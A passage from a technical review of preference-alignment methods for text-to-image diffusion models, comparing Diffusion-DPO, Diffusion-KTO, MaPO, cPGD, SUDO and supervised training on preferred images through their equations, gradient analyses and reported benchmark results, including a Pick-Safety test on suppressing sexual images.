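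Its toy experiment used points on a plane, with the preferred points in two clusters in a 6:4 ratio and the unwanted points in a third. After training with Diffusion-DPO, a small diffusion model avoided the unwanted region but scattered its samples fairly evenly. Under the reversed objective, the samples gathered in the larger preferred cluster. This was more precise, but the other cluster held 40% of the preferred points. In both cases, the unwanted points steered the model away from their region.

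### Diffusion-KTO: single images labelled good or bad

Training against bad images doesn't require pairs. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, train on images that each have one label, such as a like or a dislike. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, is named after Kahneman-Tversky optimization for language models, which draws on Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

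Let $y$ be $+1$ for a good image and $-1$ for a bad one, and let $s(x) = -\kappa\, d(x)$ be the implicit reward at one denoising step. Diffusion-KTO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U\big(y\,[\,s(x) - Q_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)\right]$$

The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ estimates, from a batch of unrelated examples, how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. It can't fall below zero. A good image adds utility when its implicit reward is above that point, and a bad image adds utility when its reward is below it. Li and colleagues tried several shapes for $U$, including a concave one that makes the method similar to Diffusion-DPO, and found that the S-shaped sigmoid worked best.

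With the sigmoid, and with $Q_{\text{ref}}$ held fixed, the gradient of the loss for one image is

$$y\,\kappa\,\sigma'\big(s(x) - Q_{\text{ref}}\big)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x), \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$$

For a good image, the Diffusion-KTO gradient is the SFT_Chosen gradient with a variable weight, and for a bad image the sign is reversed. The weight is largest when the image is at the reference point and shrinks on either side of it. Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Diffusion-KTO's weighting should limit the harm from mislabelled images, since an image that strongly contradicts the rest of the data soon gets almost no weight. It would also neglect correctly labelled images that are hard for the model. Li and colleagues cite tests on language models in which the original KTO method handled noisy labels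 well.

Diffusion-KTO split the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 into single images for training. It counted an image as good if it had won at least one comparison and as bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. Wallace and colleagues used 851,293 pairs, which suggests that the average good image won three or four of them, although the two groups may have treated ties differently. SFT_Chosen includes a winning image once for each pair it won, while Diffusion-KTO's split includes it only once.

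The split also loses information, because a good image that lost to a better one counts as bad, and a poor image that beat a worse one counts as good. Diffusion-DPO keeps each image paired with the one it was judged against. Diffusion-KTO is a more natural fit for data that was never paired, such as likes and dislikes on a website.

### Reference mismatch

The reference model keeps training stable, but it also changes what the loss requires. Hong and colleagues argue that an aligned model should be more likely to make the winner than the loser:

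$$\log p_\theta(x^w \mid c) > \log p_\theta(x^l \mid c)$$

Diffusion-DPO instead trains the model to improve on the winner by more than it improves on the loser, compared with the reference model. Rearranged, that condition is

$$\log p_\theta(x^w \mid c) - \log p_\theta(x^l \mid c) > \log p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)$$

The right-hand side is the reference model's own margin, and a model can exceed that margin without making the winner more likely than the loser. In 2024, Hong and colleagues described two forms of "reference mismatch", their term for a large gap between the preference data and the reference model.

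In reference-chosen mismatch, the reference model rarely makes images like the winners, as when the winners are cartoons and it mostly makes photographs. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to make the loser as the winner. If training raises the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's by a factor of 20, then at $\beta = 1$ the model already assigns a 95% chance to the user's choice, and the adaptive weight for that pair has fallen to 5% of its maximum. Yet the model is still 50 times as likely to make the loser.

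In reference-rejected mismatch, the reference model rarely makes images like the losing ones, so the absolute condition holds before training begins. Hong and colleagues conclude that such a model has little left to learn from Diffusion-DPO, and that the training may not suppress the losing images strongly enough. They tested this with pairs in which the losing images were sexual.

The argument is stronger for the first form, because a relative margin can leave an unlikely winner less likely than its loser. For the second form, the inequality alone doesn't show that training will be weak. Diffusion-DPO requires the model to exceed the reference model's margin, however large that is, and every pair starts with the same adaptive weight, whichever image the reference model makes more likely. If training does stall on such data, something other than the inequality must be the cause.

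The absolute condition is also a debatable goal. Under the penalised objective, a rare kind of image should stay fairly rare unless people like it a great deal. This protects the model's range, which suits a team that wants somewhat better pictures, but it is a defect for a team that wants every picture to be a cartoon. SFT_Chosen has no such restraint because its target is the winners' distribution. Reference mismatch is therefore as much an argument for training on winners as for a new way of using losers.

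Lowering $\beta$ enough can make the winner likelier than the loser at the optimum. In the example, if people's choices imply a reward gap of 3, this happens once $\beta$ falls below about 0.43. But Hong and colleagues argue that a low $\beta$ damages image quality in practice, because it also weakens the pressure to keep the images likely. In their earlier cartoon test, cutting $\beta$ from 2,500 to 50 did not produce cartoons when the prompt contained photographic terms.

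The 2026 version replaces the two forms of mismatch with a single definition, the divergence between the preference data and the reference model. Hong and colleagues estimated it by comparing generated images with training images using DINOv2, a vision model that turns pictures into vectors. Of five tasks, learning a specific object or pet from a few photos had the largest mismatch, and general preference training had the smallest. The mismatch argument is therefore weakest for general preference data, which is what papers most often use to test SFT_Chosen.

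Hong and colleagues also say that DPO assumes its pairs come from the optimal model, which is rarely true of preference datasets. The ideal calculation doesn't need that assumption if the pairs cover the relevant images and the model of people's choices is correct. The source of the pairs matters more when data is limited, because the loss doesn't directly constrain how the model treats kinds of images that never appear in them.

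### MaPO: a supervised loss plus a margin

MaPO drops the reference model and keeps the loser. Its loss in the 2024 version is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}}(\theta) = L(c, x^w; \theta) + \lambda\left[-\log \sigma\big(T\,[\,\phi(x^w) - \phi(x^l)\,]\big)\right]$$

The first term is the SFT_Chosen loss. The second is the margin term, with a weight $\lambda$ that Hong and colleagues call $\beta$, although it isn't the price of leaving a reference model. The score $\phi$ depends on the trained model's denoising error $z$ on the image:

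$$\phi = \frac{z}{e^{z} - 1}$$

A perfectly denoised image scores 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the error grows. The score uses only the trained model, so the margin term compares winner and loser in absolute terms, which the mismatch argument supports.

The gradient of the margin term is

$$T\,\sigma\big(T\,[\,\phi(x^l) - \phi(x^w)\,]\big)\,\big[f(z^w)\,\nabla_\theta z^w - f(z^l)\,\nabla_\theta z^l\big], \qquad f(z) = \frac{z e^z - e^z + 1}{(e^z - 1)^2}$$

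As in Diffusion-DPO, the factor outside the brackets shrinks once the winning image is well ahead of the losing one. The new part, $f$, is the slope of the score without its minus sign, and it gives each image its own weight.

| Error $z$ | Score $\phi$ | Weight $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The decay limits how far the loss can push a losing image away. As the losing image's error rises, its weight drops towards zero, while a winning image with a low error keeps a weight near one half. Hong and colleagues wanted this limit because work on language models had found that suppressing rejected answers without restraint can degrade the whole model.

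The decay has very little effect at ordinary error levels. In the paper's pseudocode, $z$ is half the mean squared error. A model that always predicted zero noise would have a mean squared error of about 1, so $z$ would be 0.5 and the weight would still be 0.42. The decay is a safeguard against collapse, and before a collapse nearly all of the limit on the push comes from the logistic factor.

In the pseudocode, with the paper's usual setting of $T = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the margin term's gradient on the winner's error is about six times the supervised term's when the winner's and loser's errors are small and equal. The two gradients become about equal once the loser's mean squared error exceeds the winner's by 0.01. MaPO therefore starts out mainly as a contrast between winners and losers, and becomes more like SFT_Chosen as it separates them. The choice of $\lambda$ matters, as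 a run at 0.01 did not converge within 2,000 steps.

The 2026 version changes the formula. It raises the score to a power $\gamma$ (again called $\beta$ in the paper), divides the margin term by $\gamma$, and removes $T$:

$$L_{\text{MaPO}}(\theta) = L(x^w) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\phi(x^w)^\gamma - \phi(x^l)^\gamma\big)\right]$$

In this version $z$ is the full error, and the decay is much steeper. With $\gamma = 512$, one of the values tested for learning specific objects, an image with an error of 0.01 has only about 8% of the weight of an image with no error, and an image with an error of 0.02 has 0.6%. The difference between two scores lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the logistic factor can no longer approach zero, and the decay alone has to limit the push. Hong and colleagues report that a larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on the supervised term, which suits tasks with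 a large mismatch.

The MaPO paper justifies its new score by noting that the Bradley-Terry model accepts any score that ranks images correctly, and DPO's ratio of probabilities is one option. But denoising error also depends on what is in the picture. A plain blue sky is easier to denoise than a crowded market, for almost any model. If people prefer the market, MaPO treats the market's higher error as a sign that the model favours the wrong image, and keeps training it to correct this. Diffusion-DPO's frozen reference model causes reference mismatch, but subtracting its error on the same picture removes much of this difference in difficulty, which makes the errors of two different images easier to compare.

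Dropping the frozen reference model does save resources. Besides the 14.5% cut in training time, Hong and colleagues measured 17.5% less peak memory than with Diffusion-DPO, not counting the model itself, when they trained SDXL on four A100 graphics processors. The largest batch that fitted on each processor rose from 4 to 16. MaPO makes half as many noise predictions per pair, but the predictions it skips take less computation than the ones it keeps, because a frozen model needs no gradients.

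## The case for keeping supervised training and using losers in another way

In the third view, a team keeps supervised training on preferred images because it is stable, even if it believes that rejected images carry useful information. The team introduces the contrast between good and bad images elsewhere, either when the model generates an image or through artificial comparisons that don't require images people rejected.

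### Two supervised models and a guided sampler

Jiang and colleagues move the whole comparison to sampling time. Their method, contrastive Preference-Guided Diffusion (cPGD), fine-tunes one copy of the base model on winners and another on losers, both with the denoising loss. The first copy is SFT_Chosen. The second learns to make the kind of picture that people rejected. To generate an image, all three models predict the noise at each step, and the sampler combines their predictions:

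$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{win}} - \epsilon_{\text{lose}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the winner and loser models supplying the two predictions, so it amplifies the difference between training on winners and training on losers. The same paper also describes PGD, which replaces the winner model with a Diffusion-DPO model and the loser model with the base model.

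The earlier calculation shows what cPGD aims at. If the guidance works as intended, the sampler draws images from roughly

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{p_w(x)}{p_l(x)}\right)^{w}$$

When both images in a pair come from the same distribution, the ratio of the winners' distribution to the losers' is $W(x)/(1-W(x))$, the odds that image $x$ beats a random rival. These odds have no upper limit, whereas training on winners alone can at most double an image's probability. In the example with 40% bad images and 90% accurate labels, the rate of bad images falls to 20.8% with winners alone, 10.8% with the ratio at $w = 1$, and 2.1% at $w = 2$.

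Subtracting the loser model also cancels much of what winners and losers have in common, including the general quality of the pool they came from. For the strong base model in the earlier example, guidance at $w = 1$ would cut the rate of bad images from 10% to 2.0%, while training on winners would raise it to 20.8%. For the weak base model, guidance would cut the rate from 60% to only 19.3%, while training on winners would cut it to 7.2%. These are ideal figures for fully trained models, and real guidance only approximates the target.

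Jiang and colleagues trained each copy for just 500 steps, so the two copies differ little and sampling requires a large weight to amplify the difference. In their tests on SDXL, scores rose until the weight reached about 6 and then fell, though less for models with less training. Higher weights also made the images look less natural.

### How much the guidance helped

The table shows win rates over the base model on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The Diffusion-DPO rows use checkpoints released by that method's authors. HPS v3 is a newer version of HPS v2.

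| Model and method | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPS v3 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| SDXL, cPGD | 80.0% | 80.2% | 77.1% | 50.9% | 64.9% | 69.8% |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 76.4% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 65.1% | 55.9% | 60.6% |
| SD 1.5, cPGD | 76.9% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 63.2% | 59.9% | 72.2% |

cPGD leads on everything except the aesthetic score. Averaged over these prompts and PartiPrompts, it won 70.8% of comparisons on SDXL, against 65.2% for Diffusion-DPO, and 68.8% against 63.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, the released Diffusion-KTO checkpoint for Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 69.9%, and it needs only one model at sampling time.

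Human judges saw a smaller difference. Jiang and colleagues showed 20 people the images that six systems made for each of 55 prompts, and let them pick up to three. The participants picked cPGD's image 33.0% of the time, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5% and the base model's 18.9%. With so few people and prompts, the gap between the first two could be due to chance. PGD did much better, at 45.5%, although its signal comes from a model trained with losers in the loss. This suggests guided sampling matters more than keeping losers out of training. Jiang and colleagues suspect the format favoured PGD because people tend to pick the most distinctive images.

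It is also hard to tell how much the loser model contributes. Jiang and colleagues list SFT_Chosen among their baselines but don't report its results in their win-rate tables. In their appendix, they also test a supervised loss that gives more weight to pairs with a larger preference margin. With the same guidance weight, this version won between 58.2% of comparisons (on PickScore) and 76.2% (on HPS v2), while the plain loss stayed near 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 80.0% in the table, since the main description of cPGD uses the plain loss. If cPGD does need the margin weights, its training relies partly on comparing preferred and rejected images.

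### What the guidance costs

Training the two copies takes little compute, but sampling with all three models takes 3.0 times as long as using SDXL alone. Guiding only the first 10 of 50 steps cuts this to 1.4 times, but also lowers the PickScore win rate from 79.1% to 70.2%.

Training a single model to reproduce the guided predictions avoids the extra sampling time. Jiang and colleagues trained one this way for another 500 steps on Pick-a-Pic images. This distilled model beat Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and HPS v3 and was competitive on ImageReward.

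They also tried a shortcut with no further training, which multiplies the difference between the two copies' weights by 10 and adds the result to the base model's weights. This works to the extent that small changes in the weights affect the predictions roughly linearly. The merged model averaged 69.7% on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, compared with 70.5% for full guidance and 66.3% for Diffusion-DPO, so the extra sampling time that full guidance needs is not a strong objection to cPGD.

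### Losers made from winners

cPGD still needs people to have rejected something. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SUDO*, create the contrast from winning images alone. They describe the loser as a downgraded version of the winner, but in practice it is another image picked at random from the training set. A good picture of a castle might become the loser for a prompt about a cat. Half of the SUDO loss is the denoising loss on the winner, and the other half is the Diffusion-DPO loss on the winner and the random image.

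The random image is usually about as attractive as the winner, so this contrast mainly teaches the model to match the prompt and can teach it little about what people find beautiful. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts fit this explanation (CLIP and ImageReward scores are multiplied by 100).

| Training | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.57 | 32.58 | -14.81 |
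| Winners only | 21.10 | 33.75 | 45.03 |
| SUDO, random image as loser | 21.23 | 34.79 | 71.00 |
| SUDO, blurred winner as loser | 20.80 | 33.22 | 4.26 |
| SUDO, winner with swapped patches as loser | 20.85 | 32.71 | 24.21 |

Using a damaged copy of the winner as the loser gave worse results than using no loser. Peng and colleagues conclude that badly degraded images harm this kind of learning. This may be because the base model rarely makes blurred or scrambled pictures, so learning to avoid them doesn't correct its real faults.

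SUDO helped more on SDXL, where training on winners alone lowered ImageReward from 50.6 to 30.9 and SUDO raised it to 104.0. But Diffusion-DPO, which uses real losers, still did better on PickScore, beating the base model on 72.6% of prompts compared with 60.8% for SUDO.

When Peng and colleagues removed the supervised half of the loss, ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 71.0 to 67.8, and PickScore rose slightly. This weakens the case for keeping the denoising loss, although the other half of the loss also trains the model to denoise winners. SUDO needs no new labels, but it needs a reference model and processes a second image at every step. Peng and colleagues warn that random images may not work as losers when the training set is very small.

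### Changing the prompt instead of the image

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* presents Text Preference Optimization, which targets prompt matching more directly. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrites each image's prompt so that it no longer fits the image. The rewrite may change the number of objects, their style, their positions or the setting, for example by replacing "inside" with "outside". The DPO version then trains the model so that its improvement over the reference model on that image is larger with the true prompt than with the false one.

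Both sides of this comparison use the same image, so the loss doesn't treat any image as bad in itself or compare an easy image with a difficult one. Even so, image quality fell in early runs after several hundred steps. The researchers fixed this by capping the error on the false prompt, so that raising it further no longer lowered the loss.

They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the denoising loss on several hundred thousand images from DALL·E 3, a stronger model, and then applied their method. The supervised model beat the base model on 76.3% of prompts from the HPD v2 test set by PickScore and 52.0% by CLIP score. Applying their method raised these win rates to 83.3% and 56.0%.

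Training on Pick-a-Pic winners gave less favourable results. On that dataset's test prompts, the DPO version won 62.6% of comparisons by CLIP score, against 61.2% for ordinary supervised training, but only 75.8% by HPS v2, against 84.2%. The supervised figures come from a different paper, so the settings may not match. Still, the results suggest that false prompts help a model follow instructions but teach it little about people's taste.

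The method requires at least one language-model edit per image, and some edits are poor training examples. Leaving out edits that change position improved three of the four scores for the KTO version, perhaps because "left" and "right" are ambiguous when the prompt doesn't give a viewpoint.

### The model's own images as losers

The losing images can also come from the model itself. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) takes its comparison images from the model's checkpoints, so training doesn't need losers picked by people. SPIN-Diffusion also uses earlier checkpoints, but according to Wu, Ruan and colleagues in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), it has several stages that need careful tuning.

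Losing images generated by the model itself show faults that it really has, which random or blurred images may not. But the team has to generate these images for training, and the labels may be wrong because nobody has compared the two pictures. A strong model's own image may be better than a winner from Pick-a-Pic, and training against it would then push the model in the wrong direction.

Wu and colleagues propose a single-stage method called Diffusion-DRO. Its core loss, before a threshold that limits training on examples the model already handles well, is

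$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x_t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on a good image $\bar x$. The second rewards the model when its prediction for a noisy image $x_t$ differs from that of a recent copy of itself, which is generating the image.

In the published settings, Wu and colleagues update the copy after every training step, so the model and the copy make identical predictions when the next step begins, and the gradient of this second term is zero. If the code follows the printed algorithm, training never pushes the model away from its own images. The method is then supervised training with a threshold, which skips an image once the model has improved enough on it.

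Diffusion-DRO improved on ordinary supervised training in its paper's tests. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same 500 images, and Diffusion-DRO won 71.2% of direct comparisons by PickScore and 57.8% by ImageReward on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. Its training took 20 to 25 hours on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, with 20 sampling steps to generate each comparison image.

*Self-NPO* (2025) criticises methods that pair good example images with a model's own output. It argues that these methods resemble plain supervised training and can't exceed the quality of their examples, and notes that most of their tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5 rather than SDXL. Self-NPO uses no example images. It trains a deliberately worse model and uses it in classifier-free guidance, much as cPGD uses its loser model.

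### Supervised training first, preferences second

The most familiar way to keep supervised training is to follow it with a preference objective, as many large image-model teams do. Wu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took the model trained on their 500 images and trained it further with Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO or Diffusion-SPO. Diffusion-SPO generates candidates during denoising and trains on the best and worst. The table gives average scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

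| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.68 | 5.93 | 0.337 | 0.18 |
| Supervised only | 21.24 | 6.34 | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-DPO only | 21.00 | 5.96 | 0.343 | 0.34 |
| Supervised, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 6.35 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion-KTO only | 21.17 | 6.20 | 0.344 | 0.67 |
| Supervised, then Diffusion-KTO | 21.25 | 6.34 | 0.330 | 0.76 |
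| Diffusion-SPO only | 21.17 | 6.23 | 0.315 | 0.33 |
| Supervised, then Diffusion-SPO | 20.75 | 5.93 | 0.342 | 0.23 |

Supervised training produced nearly all of the gain. Diffusion-DPO then added 0.07 to PickScore, about an eighth of what supervised training had added, and Diffusion-KTO added almost nothing. Diffusion-SPO lost most of the improvement from supervised training. Wu and colleagues suggest that supervised training had made Diffusion-SPO's candidates too similar to give useful comparisons.

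As with Emu, the result is stronger evidence about careful selection than about SFT_Chosen, because the 500 images were those HPS v2 rated highest in the whole Pick-a-Pic training set. The scoring models in the table are also meant to predict similar preferences to HPS v2, so they may give the same images high scores.

Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare Diffusion-DRO with the two-stage Diffusion-DPO model. A majority preferred Diffusion-DRO's image for 34 of 60 prompts, which is too close to half to show that either method is better.

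A second stage can also do harm if its losers are poorly chosen. *Free Lunch Alignment* continued training its supervised model with Diffusion-DPO, using losers that the same model had generated from the false prompts. The model's win rate on the HPD v2 test prompts, as scored by HPS v2, fell from 75.8% to 59.0%. With Diffusion-KTO and losers made in the same way, the win rate was 76.0%.

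## Does training on winners make losing images less likely?

The losing image doesn't appear in the SFT_Chosen loss, so nothing in the loss directly penalises the model for generating it. In 2024, Hong and colleagues gave this as a reason training on winners may not suppress unwanted images.

People usually answer that probabilities add up to 1, so if the winners become more likely, something else must become less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a paper on language models that write code, makes the stronger claim that raising the model's confidence in the preferred answer lowers its confidence in all the others.

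### What has to become less likely

Training on winners doesn't necessarily make losing images less likely, because the probabilities only have to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the winner a probability of 1%, the loser 1% and everything else 98%. Training could raise the winner to 3% and the loser to 2% while everything else falls to 95%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the opposite case in language models trained with DPO, where the chosen and rejected answers can both become less likely as probability moves to answers outside the pair.

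With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on winners makes images that usually lose rarer, as the formula for the winners' distribution showed. But an image that lost one comparison may not usually lose. In the running example, where 40% of images are bad and labels are right 90% of the time, 59.2% of the losers are bad and 40.8% are good. The good ones lost either to another good image or because the label was wrong. Since good images as a group rise from 60% to 79.2% of the output, about two in five losers become more likely even in this ideal case.

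A team would want that, so the objection applies better to the faults in losing images than to every losing image. It is also stronger for a real training run, which stops well short of the ideal limit. In a short run, the effect on losing images depends on how the network shares its weights between images.

### The effect of one training step

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the denoising loss on the winner and $g_l$ the gradient on the loser. One step of SFT_Chosen with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to

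$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_w$$

For a small step, the change in the loser's loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L(c, x^l; \theta') - L(c, x^l; \theta) \approx g_l \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on the winner then also lowers the loser's loss, which makes the loser more likely. If the gradients are at right angles, the loser's loss does not change, and if they point in opposite directions, it rises.

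Suppose a model has only two weights, a winner gradient of $(1, 0)$, a loser gradient of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. SFT_Chosen changes the weights by $-0.1 \times (1, 0)$, so the winner's loss falls by $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$ and the loser's by $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$.

Subtracting the loser's gradient gives $(0.4, -0.8)$ instead. The winner's loss falls by $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, and the loser's loss rises by $-0.1 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.8) = 0.04$.

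| Training step | Winner's loss | Loser's loss | Growth in the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | -0.10 | -0.06 | 0.04 |
| Winner minus loser | -0.04 | +0.04 | 0.08 |

Training on the winner alone makes both images more likely, but the winner's likelihood rises more, which widens the gap between them. Subtracting the loser's gradient makes the gap grow twice as much and makes the loser less likely, but the winner's likelihood rises more slowly.

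A winner-only step can also lower the loser's loss more than the winner's. For example, if the loser's gradient were twice as long, at $(1.2, 1.6)$, the step would lower the loser's loss by 0.12. The loser's gradient could be this much longer when the model fits the loser much worse than the winner.

The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters more for large steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a similar calculation on language models in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They used gradient dot products to predict how one training step would change the model's loss on a separate set of answers, and the squared correlation between the predicted and measured changes was close to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's more detailed version of the formula, in which a separate term measures how far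 the outputs for two different inputs depend on the same weights.

### When a winner and a loser pull the same way

For a diffusion model, the dot product can be broken down further. Every noise prediction implies a guess $\hat x_0$ at the clean image. Since $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in that guess:

$$\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(x_0 - \hat x_0)$$

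The chain rule, which Fu and colleagues apply to winner and loser gradients, then gives, for one time step,

$$g_w \cdot g_l = \frac{4\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,(x^w - \hat x^w)^{\top} J_w J_l^{\top} (x^l - \hat x^l)$$

The matrices $J_w$ and $J_l$ record how the network's outputs for the two noisy images respond to each weight.

At high noise levels, noisy copies of the two images look almost the same, so the network's prediction for both is close to its average picture for the prompt, and the two matrices are nearly equal. The sign of the dot product depends mostly on whether the winner and the loser differ from that average picture in the same way. For example, if the model's lighthouses are usually dull and both images are vivid, training on the winner makes the loser more likely, but if the winner is brighter than usual and the loser is darker, it tends to make the loser less likely. At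 low noise levels, the two copies are easy to tell apart, so there is less direct competition between them, but skills such as drawing sharp edges can still carry over from one to the other.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's winners should often make the losers more likely too, because many of the winners and losers come from newer generators and share features that the older model's pictures lack. This needn't harm the model. A losing image from SDXL may still be better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have made, and the added probability may come from the older model's worst pictures.

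### What researchers have measured

The clearest direct measurement comes from a language model. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two replies from an assistant. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together during training, and some rejected replies ended up more likely than the chosen ones. All three researchers also worked on the MaPO paper, which makes a similar case for image models.

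Hong, Lee and Thorne attribute this result to the lack of a penalty on rejected replies, but that can't be the whole explanation, because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the others at the same point in a sentence. The chosen and rejected replies also both answer the same question in the style of an assistant. A model trained on general text has yet to learn that style, so training on the chosen reply makes both more likely. The result disproves the claim that every other answer must become less likely, but it is weaker evidence about a model that already knows the style.

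Later work suggests that the stage of training matters too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a language model's confidence in several kinds of response during supervised fine-tuning. The confidence sometimes changes direction, and it does so at different points for different kinds of response. A measurement from early in a run may therefore be a poor guide to how likely the losing images are at the end.

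We know of no direct measurement of the losers' loss when a diffusion model is trained with SFT_Chosen. The nearest evidence is from Fu and colleagues, who plotted the losses on winners and losers while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2. Their method weakens the loser's gradient when it conflicts with the winner's. In the setting they used for Diffusion-DPO, the loser's gradient is reduced to a tenth of its strength if the model's errors on the two images are identical, and is reduced less if the errors are less alike.

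With this change, the loser's loss fell steadily along with the winner's, and the same happened with two other preference objectives. The losers became more likely even though training still pushed against them, but more weakly. SFT_Chosen removes that push entirely, which by the first-order formula would lower the loser's loss further. However, these experiments didn't test SFT_Chosen itself, and they covered only a weak base model on data from newer generators, where winners and losers should overlap a lot.

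A team could test this directly with little compute by setting aside some pairs, adding the same noise to their images, and comparing the model's denoising losses before and after SFT_Chosen. It would also need to measure the losses on some unrelated images, because the model might have become better at denoising everything. And it would need to sort the losing images by fault, since a fall in their average loss could hide a rise for images with mangled hands.

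### Winners that the model already makes

Training on winners can also leave the losing images about as likely as before simply because the model already fits the winners. This happens when the winners are ordinary outputs of the base model for the same prompts, so the model has almost nothing to learn from them.

The rule that probabilities add up to 1 is enough to prove this. When images come from the model's own distribution, the average gradient of their log-probability is

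$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The denoising loss behaves the same way. A well-trained network predicts the average noise consistent with each noisy image, and if the images come from the model itself, that average is already right. A single image still produces a gradient because its noise differs from the average, but over many images these gradients average to zero. Their average dot product with any loser's gradient is then also zero, so to first order the losers stay equally likely.

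In practice the gradient is close to zero but not exactly zero. Teams usually generate the images with classifier-free guidance, so they differ somewhat from the model's unguided output, and training on them nudges the model towards its guided output. A small training set also leaves some random gradient that doesn't cancel, and many passes over it can make the model memorise particular pictures.

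This problem arises when the winners are a representative sample of what the model already makes and the unwanted images come from another source. It doesn't arise when people have picked the winners from the model's own images, because those winners differ from the average output in the ways people liked, and the gradient moves the model in that direction.

### Pick-Safety

Hong and colleagues built a dataset of almost exactly this kind, Pick-Safety, in 2024. They took 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 that contained words such as "woman" or "girl", and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reduce each to a one-sentence description of about 25 words, without style terms. SDXL made the winner from this description alone and the loser from the same description with a phrase asking for nudity and sexual content added in front.

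They fine-tuned SDXL on these pairs with SFT_Chosen, Diffusion-DPO and MaPO. The batch size was 64, and the paper's default of 2,000 steps would mean about 128 passes over the data. They tested the models on I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to make image models produce unsafe pictures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, chose between two pictures for each prompt.

GPT-4o preferred MaPO's image to SFT_Chosen's in 92% of cases and to Diffusion-DPO's in 87%. For one prompt, which asked for a naked woman, unmodified SDXL, SFT_Chosen and Diffusion-DPO all produced unsafe images, while MaPO's showed her fully clothed.

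The setup explains much of SFT_Chosen's failure. Its winners are SDXL's own images for plain prompts, so the average gradient should be close to zero. Nudity appears only in the losers, which SFT_Chosen throws away. The training prompts don't ask for nudity, so the model never gets an example of a safe picture for an unsafe request. The experiment shows that SFT_Chosen can't teach a model to avoid something that only the losers contain, but it is much weaker evidence about Pick-a-Pic, where people chose the winners from images made by several generators.

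Diffusion-DPO does train against the losing images, yet it lost almost as often, so the missing penalty isn't a complete explanation either. Hong and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's result to reference mismatch. Whatever the cause, adding losing images to the loss is not enough by itself to make a model safe.

Work on language models suggests one reason losing images might matter more in a test like this. Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into a part from the chosen answers and a part from the rejected ones, and asked which part moved the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. The chosen part was mainly responsible on prompts like those in the training data, but on prompts from another dataset it contributed more only at first, and the rejected part contributed more later. I2P's prompts also differ from the plain descriptions in Pick-Safety, though a result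 about helpful text may not carry over to unsafe images.

### How far the win rates can be trusted

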